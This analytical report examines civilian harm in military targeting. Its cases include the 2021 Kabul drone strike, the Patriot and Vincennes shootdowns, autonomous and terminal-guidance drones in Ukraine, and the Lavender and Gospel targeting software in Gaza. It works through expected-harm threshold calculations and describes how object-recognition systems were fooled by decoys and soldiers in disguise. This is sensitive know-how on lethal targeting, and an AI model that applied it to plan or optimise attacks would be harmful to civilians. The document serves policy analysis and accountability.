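The Kabul strike came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 Americans and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American intelligence had warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of ISIS, would use a Toyota Corolla in another attack. On 29 August, a team in Qatar watched a Corolla for eight hours and then ordered a drone strike on it in a courtyard. The missile killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The driver was an aid worker, and Common Dreams, an American news site, reports that the team mistook his water containers for explosives.

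Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, saw no reason to doubt the original intelligence. He said the mistake was probably in linking it to a particular house and car, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Confirmation bias sustained the error, because people who already suspected the driver saw his ordinary working day as preparation for an attack. Said also told reporters that the airport bombing had put the force under great stress, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

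CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the team also missed a child, who appeared in video of the compound two minutes before launch. Trees and a roof overhang blocked part of the view, according to military documents examined by Airwars, a London organisation that monitors civilian harm. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the inspector general also found that a lack of high-resolution video was a factor.

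Said called the strike an honest mistake and found no negligence or violation of the law. Human Rights Watch (2021) disagreed, arguing that the team had not taken all feasible steps to avoid harming civilians. Outsiders cannot fully check either conclusion because the investigation remains classified.

A stricter threshold for identifying the driver could have stopped this strike if the team had estimated its certainty properly. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that the intelligence was right, an 80 per cent chance that the team had found the right house, and an 80 per cent chance that it was following the right car. The chance that all three were true would be only about 58 per cent. People who have spent eight hours watching events that seem to fit together may feel much surer than that.

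But a threshold that minimised expected deaths might have allowed the strike. If a second bombing would have killed 180 people and a mistaken strike would kill 10, the formula for β gives a threshold of about a 5 per cent chance that the driver is a bomber. This assumes that a bomber would have got through if spared, and that nobody could have stopped him another way. If sparing a bomber had only a one in ten chance of leading to such an attack, the threshold would rise to about 36 per cent. A machine that set its own threshold would have needed these estimates within hours, in a city where the United States had just lost its ground presence outside the airport.

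A separate rule requiring near certainty of no civilian harm would not have been enough by itself, because the team had not seen the child. It could have helped if it had made them keep looking or wait for the car to leave the courtyard.

### When commanders changed the rules

The closest thing to a real-world test of stricter rules comes from Afghanistan. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force there, told his officers to "scrutinize and limit" air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. Later orders closed gaps in his directive. For example, some crews had become more careful about houses but still bombed outdoor gatherings, and some strikes that began in self-defence continued after the danger had passed.

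Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year and continued to fall. The rate per operation also fell where they could measure it, so the decline was not due only to fewer operations. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), also by Lewis, found "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no apparent increase in friendly casualties. It gives no figures for either, and Lewis was assessing changes that his own team had helped to design. Reliable counts began only in 2009, so it is hard to compare harm under the new rules with harm under the old.

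The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, which kept a separate count, attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008 and 440 in 2010. Over the same period, the deaths it attributed to insurgents rose from 1,160 to 2,080, so total civilian deaths increased. This could have happened because strict rules spared attackers who went on to kill. It could also have come from the American troop surge of those years, which spread the fighting into areas that insurgents had held. American military deaths rose from about 155 to about 500, but the number of American troops also roughly tripled. These totals are not enough to separate the effect of the rules from that of the surge.

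Besides raising the threshold, the changes gave troops better training, taught them what normal activity looked like, and provided alternatives to calling in aircraft. Better information can reduce both kinds of error, so the higher threshold alone cannot explain the fall in civilian harm.

Commanders in Afghanistan banned warning shots after a few had hit civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski found that the ban led to a net increase in civilian harm, because soldiers at checkpoints lost one of their few ways of warning a driver who had not seen their signals. With fewer warnings, more cars looked like attackers. This is the clearest case in the record of a stricter rule increasing civilian harm, although the rule restricted a way of gathering information and left the standard for lethal fire unchanged.

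The United States loosened its rules in 2017. Jim Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress that October that he had dropped a requirement for enemy fighters to be near friendly forces before aircraft could attack them. American aircraft released 1,337 weapons over Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019, according to the US Air Force. The UN mission attributed 127 civilian deaths to international air strikes in 2016 and 546 in 2019. Total deaths more than quadrupled, although deaths per weapon fell by about a fifth. This matches the argument that harm depends as much on the number of strikes as on the care taken over each one.

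The looser rules did not visibly protect American troops, whose deaths stayed at roughly 10 to 25 a year. But Afghan soldiers did most of the ground fighting by then, and their government kept their losses secret. The Taliban were also gaining territory, which would have led to more strikes under any rules. And Mattis had widened the range of people aircraft could attack, which is different from accepting more doubt about who they were.

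Counts of civilian deaths in these years also differ greatly depending on who made them. The New York Times reports that the US military counted at least 188 civilians killed by its air operations in Afghanistan since 2018. The UN mission's figure for international air strikes in 2019 alone is almost three times as high.

### Attacks on civilians around Kherson

In the cases so far, people were trying to hit lawful targets, but Russian drone operators around the Ukrainian city of Kherson have attacked civilians on purpose. In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry reported that short-range drones had killed almost 150 civilians in the area since July 2024 and injured hundreds more. The operators watched live video as they steered the drones towards people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and they also struck ambulances. Russian channels posted footage of some attacks online. The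 commission concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

A person controlled the weapon in each of these attacks and often had a clear view of the victim. Greater sensitivity or a higher threshold would not have protected anyone, because the operators were not trying to tell soldiers from civilians. Human control prevents harm only when the operator, or someone who can give the operator orders, wants to prevent it.

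Autonomous weapons would not solve this problem. Software that stopped drones from attacking cyclists or ambulances might have saved lives around Kherson, but an army that intends to terrorise a city would not install it, and could instead program its drones to attack anything that moves there.

### What AI could have changed

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest uses for AI that would leave the decision to attack with people. Software could warn operators when someone enters the target area, when a car they are tracking may have been swapped for another, when the scene has changed since planners estimated the likely harm, or when a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. These tools could interrupt a mistaken attack, much like the machine veto that Devitt and colleagues propose.

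At Kunduz, an ordinary program could have helped by comparing the gunship's aim point with the No Strike List, provided that the list was on board when the data link failed. Symbol-recognition software would probably not have helped, because CENTCOM found that the hospital had no recognised symbol that the crew could readily see at night. An autonomous weapon that relied on coordinates might have found the right building once it was close enough, but one that searched for a target profile based on the ground force's description could have chosen the hospital, as the crew did.

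Lewis and Ilachinski think that an automatic alert about passers-by might have given the team in Kabul more time to examine the courtyard. The child was visible in the video, but only part of the time, and the video was poor. An alert two minutes before launch would have saved the family only if it had been correct and the team had believed it. A detector that missed the child could have made matters worse by making the team more confident that the courtyard was empty.

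They also suggest software that gathers information about civilian life. The driver reportedly stopped at his aid organisation's office that day. The military's process checked for visits to suspected enemy sites, but not for visits to places that might show someone was harmless. With a list of aid offices, the team could have had reason to question its assumption hours before launch. Better image recognition would have helped much less, since it would only have confirmed that the car was a Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

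An AI system would have had the same shortage of evidence in Mosul. It could have scanned all 95 minutes of footage without tiring, but men opening a gate would not have shown that the house was a headquarters. After processing the footage, a well-calibrated system would have been barely more certain than before. A system trained on the coalition's own records might have learned to classify similar houses as headquarters, because the coalition had recorded the Razzos as ISIS.

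No public test seems to have replayed these strikes with such software. Lewis and Ilachinski chose tools to fit a failure they already understood, so success looks more likely than it would have been for operators who did not know what they had missed. A fair test would also include strikes that went right, to show how often the alarms would have delayed an attack on a real bomber.

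## The record of weapons that select targets themselves

Air-defence systems have the longest combat record of any weapons that can choose their own targets. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces use them. The systems fire mostly at missiles and aircraft, so they rarely have to distinguish combatants from civilians on the ground. But the loss of an aircraft usually leads to an inquiry, so their mistakes are unusually well documented.

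### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any number of false alarms was acceptable to stop a nuclear missile, and there was little else at that altitude to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to take a direct part in shooting them down.

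In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had few ways to check the classification. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's did not answer, probably because its power supply had failed without warning the pilot. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see headquarters' wider picture of the airspace.

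The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), also blamed the target profile. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system, and they had followed their rules. American investigators likewise found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

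Commanders responded by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until a person switched them to ready. On 2 April, Patriot showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an American F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

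One important difference in the official summary quoted by Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, is that the command centre ordered the launch. According to the summary, two batteries also reported the same missile, which made everyone more confident that it was real. Two radars of the same type can share a fault, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. In both versions, the commanders' extra safeguard failed because the officer who held the second key either did not know what turning it would do or could not independently check the target.

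### Two wrong out of eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success in the same war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Including the two aircraft, it made 11 engagements, of which two (18 per cent) were false.

Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot shot down an aircraft on only two of them. That is about one in 20,000, although this is not a true error rate because most sorties posed no difficulty for any battery. The false share of Patriot's engagements was so high because real missiles were extremely rare compared with coalition flights. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been false. The Board similarly described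 the system's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks and a poor match for this war.

A loose threshold can still be right when missing a target would do great harm. In February 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software stopped a battery in Saudi Arabia from tracking an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. If a missed missile kills 28 people and a false engagement kills one pilot, the formula for β gives a firing threshold of about a 3 per cent chance that the target is a missile. This assumes that the interceptor would work and that the missile would otherwise hit something. The 2003 inquiries did not have to settle this trade-off, because loaded codes, working communications and narrower criteria would have protected the aircraft without letting more missiles through.

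After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. This very strict human-set threshold did no harm only because Iraq had no more missiles to fire at the defended areas.

The army also now teaches operators that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because operators could not cope with a large missile attack without it. He argues, however, that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully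 automated, whatever the rules require of the crew.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar and has an automatic firing mode, but the captain himself decided to fire. The evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings.

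The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the airliner. From then on, much of the crew believed that an F-14 was approaching.

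According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily and was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired. But in the last half-minute before the captain decided, a crewman kept reporting that it was descending. Others later remembered it at about 7,800 feet and flying faster than it was. The officer who advised the captain on air threats did not look at the true altitude on the console in front of him, because he trusted the people making the reports. A medical team suggested that the crewman had been so sure of an attack that he misread the figures to fit.

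Senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's system. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

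Crowe's doubt counts against any claim that a machine would have spared the airliner. Aegis measured altitude accurately but could not identify types of aircraft. A crewman had labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it flew out over the water, and Crowe wrote that the captain would have had to treat it as hostile even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. The Pentagon's current Law of War Manual sets the opposite default. The aircraft was also approaching, had not answered radio warnings and was giving off no radar signals that the ship could detect. A machine programmed to fire on those grounds would have fired too, even with the correct altitude.

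Some people read the situation correctly. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, crew members recognised the contact as a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship.

Trusting the machine more might have saved the airliner, but trusting it less would probably have saved the Tornado. A general instruction to trust or doubt the system would therefore not help an operator much. Knowing which of its outputs are measurements and which are guesses would help more. The airliner's altitude was a measurement, but Patriot's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile was an inference from a broad target profile.

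The captain also had reason to fear holding fire against a real attacker. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark, which did not fire back. If holding fire would have led to 37 deaths and a false engagement to 290, the formula gives a threshold of about 89 per cent certainty. If the attack would have sunk the cruiser and killed a crew of 400, the threshold falls to 42 per cent. Nobody on the Vincennes made this calculation, and the crew could not have known how many passengers the aircraft was carrying if it was an airliner.

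### The last few seconds

The Stark's crew had left its Phalanx gun on standby, though it is uncertain whether the gun would have had a clear shot. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as an inner layer of defence against threats that have got past the fleet's other weapons. Its range is only about a mile, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in about five seconds. War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, uses ship self-defence to argue that a person in the loop sometimes makes a weapon less effective.

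A gun like this can fire on little evidence because the objects it meets are likely to be missiles. Airliners do not fly low and fast at warships, and the other defences have had a chance to identify whatever gets that close. Suppose nine in ten such objects are missiles, a missed missile kills 37 sailors and a false engagement kills two aircrew. β is then (0.1 / 0.9) × (2 / 37), or about 0.006, so the gun should fire unless its sensor reading is more than 160 times as common among aircraft as among missiles. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement that had come within about a mile of the ship.

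The same setting is dangerous when most of what approaches is friendly. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6E that was towing a practice target. Both aircrew survived. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile, and the Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the cloud and hit the battleship. The current version can also engage helicopters, drones and small boats. All three have civilian uses and are much less distinctive than a missile, so the case for a loose threshold is weaker.

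Ships with longer-range weapons have more time to react, but they have more trouble telling friendly aircraft from threats. In December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down as it returned to its carrier in the Red Sea after a Houthi attack. Both airmen ejected safely. The ship nearly shot down another F/A-18 during the same operation.

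### Weapons that armies kept away from civilians

Phalanx's short range is one of several ways armed forces have limited what autonomous weapons can encounter. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives the example of CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat on the deep seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

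LOCAAS was a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or in longer searches. A radio link to an operator would have reduced the risk, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

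Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, concludes from eight decades of combat that autonomous functions can make force more discriminate. Most of that combat record comes from homing torpedoes, guided missiles and similar weapons that attacked a target or group of targets a person had chosen. The Pentagon also had weapons that searched for their own targets, but it put them mainly where mistakes were unlikely, and some never saw combat. Their good record is evidence that limits on location and target type are effective, but it provides little evidence of how the same weapons would perform on a road that civilians share.

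### Drones in Ukraine

Most of the attack drones that Ukraine and Russia use on roads and in towns are small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to a vehicle while the link still works, and software follows it and completes the dive. A person has chosen the target, so the Pentagon would call this weapon semi-autonomous. The software can still switch to a similar vehicle nearby, and once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up.

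Terminal guidance, which lets a drone steer itself at the end of its flight, seems to make drones much more likely to hit their targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. The same year, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated success rates of 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for those with terminal guidance. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial. Soldiers and manufacturers supply much of the information about these drones, and crews may save the better equipment for easier or more valuable targets.

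In these figures, a hit means that the drone reached whatever target the pilot chose. Suppose pilots launch 1,000 drones and pick a civilian vehicle by mistake 40 times. At a success rate of 15 per cent, they hit 144 military targets and six civilian vehicles. At 75 per cent, they hit 720 and 30. Better guidance improves the drone's aim but not the pilot's choice of target, so civilian hits rise in proportion to military ones. If the army needed only 144 military hits, it could launch 200 drones and still hit only six civilian vehicles. Where pilots target civilians on purpose, as around Kherson, better guidance would increase the number of victims.

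Nobody seems to have measured the effect on civilians. United Nations monitors count the people killed and injured by short-range drones in Ukraine, but their published totals do not distinguish drones with terminal guidance from those without it.

There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian equipment and had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both had a reason to exaggerate, Saker to sell its drone and the intelligence service to make an enemy's weapon sound alarming. Neither gave an error rate or said how close a match the drone needed before it attacked.

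A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have hunted fighters in Libya without an operator. CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that the panel offered no evidence the drones had been in an autonomous mode, and that the manufacturer says a person must approve each attack. The systems whose autonomy is well established are much older. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and munitions like the Harpy as examples of weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

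CEPA expects armies to let machines choose targets mainly where training data are plentiful and civilians are easy to distinguish from military targets, as with air defences or aircraft in flight. That would continue the cautious pattern Work describes. But a country that is short of pilots and faces heavy jamming has strong reasons to go further.

### Recognition outside the training data

Whether a weapon can select targets safely depends partly on how well its software recognises them in conditions its designers did not prepare it for. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a missile in images taken at an angle. On images taken from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but it estimated its own accuracy at about 90 per cent.

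Weather can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Project Maven's software managed about 60 per cent, and about 30 per cent in snow. This is one of the few public comparisons of people and machines on a military recognition task. It doesn't include how often each mistook something else for a tank, which can lead to civilian deaths.

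People can also fool recognition software on purpose. In a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having eight US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, according to Scharre's 2023 book, though a human sentry would have spotted the box. Missing these targets would not have directly harmed civilians, but an army whose system kept missing attackers might loosen its engagement threshold to catch them.

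Decoys also fool people. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone operators had seen the copies on video and mistaken them for real launchers.

All of these results predate the current generation of AI models, which recognise far more kinds of object. CEPA's figure of 65 per cent for the best object detector of its day is also out of date. That figure is a score on a standard benchmark, averaged over many thresholds, not the share of objects the detector got right. Newer models would probably do better on the same images, but a small drone cannot carry the computers that run the largest models.

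Surrender is the hardest case to test and perhaps the most important one for weapons that attack people. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. The soldiers had held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and the pilots read it and held their fire. There seems to be no published test of whether a targeting system would recognise such a sign, raised hands or a rifle thrown to the ground. Engineers could stage one with actors, some of whom surrender in ways that the system's training images did not show.

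### The comparison nobody has made

People who select aircraft targets without a machine's help make the same kinds of mistakes. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past a pair of US Army helicopters over Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, and all six crew members survived. Newdick's first report compared the losses to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but a Kuwaiti fighter jet soon became the suspect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

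Such cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because inquiries happen only after a mistake. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had been involved in disasters. They argue convincingly that automation has left operators with a small but extremely difficult role. They did not try to count how often an operator stopped a bad launch, or how often the machine was right when the operator would have been wrong.

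No public data set compares wrongful deaths per engagement between machine-selected and human-selected targets. The 2003 Patriot record comes closest for machine selection, since it includes the number of engagements, the number of errors and a rough count of the friendly aircraft in the sky. But it covers only 11 engagements, a crew took part in them, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. For human selection, the official counts of civilian deaths are too low, as Khan and Gopal found in Iraq. Machines have also mostly selected missiles at sea and in the air, while people have selected houses, cars and men on foot, so even perfect totals would not separate the effect of who or what selects the target from the effect of the setting.

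A fair comparison would test human operators and autonomous weapons on the same scenes, independently establish what each object was, and count what they spared as well as what they hit. Weapons with sensors already record much of the data needed. Tapes from the Vincennes showed within weeks that the airliner it shot down had been climbing, although several of the crew remembered it descending.

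## Human approval of AI target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Israeli forces in Gaza and American forces in Iran have used software that recommends what or whom to attack. A person approves each strike, so these decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons. Their record shows how well human approval protects civilians when the person approving strikes has a queue of targets to review and their commander wants those targets struck.

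Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support software in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They divide an attack into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and draw up lists, forces find and attack the targets, and analysts assess the results. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase, while decision-support software can work in several, so it can shape a strike long before anyone launches a weapon.

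An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter can kill him at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software kills him only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk to civilians direct and the second indirect, but they warn that someone who relies too heavily on the software can become a "passive approver". The farmer is then in almost as much danger as he would be from the autonomous weapon.

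### What Lavender and Gospel reportedly did

Much of what the public knows about Israel's systems comes from Yuval Abraham's reporting in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His sources are anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes important parts of their account.

The Israeli military does not dispute the existence of Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023, the military described it as a tool that quickly extracts intelligence and passes a recommendation to an analyst, who makes his own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, a new system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

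Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, Abraham reported in April 2024 after interviewing six intelligence officers. Engineers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looked for people with similar features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home.

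The military replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. This account is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk that the Guardian later reported. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. His team then set a threshold. He also said intelligence officers made the final decisions.

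### Twenty seconds per name

According to Abraham's sources, analysts checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names about two weeks into the war and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. The sources said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The military says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Both accounts could be true if practice differed from the directives.

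If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people marked by mistake. The real number could be higher, because the check was reportedly for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and police, while the legal test is whether a person was a fighter. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have made the system more likely to flag others like them. Other mistakes involved men who shared a name with a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone.

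A quick check that the target is a man would catch none of these errors. In Douer and Meyer's model, an officer who approves every man on the list has no responsibility for which men are attacked. One of Abraham's sources said he was only a stamp of approval. Another said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for using the software, but it doesn't justify such a short check.

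Shereshevsky thinks many lawyers and ethicists are too quick to blame automation bias, although several of the laboratory experiments found it. In an experiment he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when many bystanders might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiment found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

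His result is compatible with Abraham's account. The officers say the army excused them from checking and pressed them for more targets, which would lead even people who distrusted the software to approve targets quickly. Training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless they also had the time and the intelligence files to act on their doubts.

Some mistakes came after approval and would have happened even if the target's score had been accurate. Officers sometimes bombed a house hours after a Where's Daddy? alert that the man was home, without checking again. Sources told Abraham that in some cases the man had left and the bomb killed only his family.

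### The score cut-off and the permitted deaths

People set and changed the score at which a man became a target. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers as targets. On days when officers ran short of targets, they attacked men with lower scores. Each time they lowered the cut-off, the 90 per cent figure became less reliable, because the men they added looked less like known militants than those already on the list. The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist implies that no such cut-off existed, and nobody has published the numbers.

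People also set how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham reported that early in the war officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and that commanders several times approved more than 100 deaths to kill a senior one. The military responded that it weighs the expected harm for each strike separately and does not set such figures by category.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli military order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often attacked only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. According to the report, the military halved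 the limit for strikes on many low-ranking militants in November 2023.

A hypothetical example can separate the effects of the two decisions. Suppose a strict cut-off leads to 1,000 strikes, 10 per cent of them on the wrong man, and a looser one adds 500 strikes, 30 per cent of them on the wrong man. Suppose also that each strike kills an average of 0.5 bystanders under a tight limit on bystander deaths and three under a loose limit.

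| Score cut-off | Limit on bystander deaths | Men attacked by mistake | Bystanders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Tight | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Loose | Tight | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Strict | Loose | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Loose | Loose | 250 | 4,500 | 4,750 |

Loosening the limit multiplies the deaths by about five, while lowering the cut-off raises them by about half to two thirds. Most of the extra people killed under the lower cut-off are bystanders, because it leads to more strikes. Even if the software never picked the wrong man, 1,500 strikes under the loose limit would still kill 4,500 bystanders.

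These averages are invented, and a limit of 20 does not mean that 20 people died each time. A lower cut-off with a tight limit could do as much damage as the loose limit if it led to about four times as many strikes. But the reported change in the limit was large and applied to strikes on correctly identified militants as well as mistaken ones, so it probably affected the toll more than the cut-off did. The toll also rose because commanders chose to pursue junior militants in large numbers and officers often chose to attack them at home, where their families were.

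Applying the limit also depended on an estimate of how many people were in the building. The New York Times found that officers often relied on a simple model based largely on mobile phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood. If the model missed a family sheltering with relatives, an officer could approve a strike whose estimated death toll was within the limit but which killed far more people than the limit allowed.

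Nobody outside the military can measure how much each decision contributed. That would require knowing which strikes began with Lavender, what score each target had and who died. Gaza's health ministry publishes a death toll that does not separate fighters from civilians or link deaths to the software.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first missile struck the lower floor. Soon after, another hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

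Later counts of the deaths from the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, are lower and closer together than the early ones. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) later cited 156 from Minab's prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, from independent investigators. Amnesty International also counted 156.

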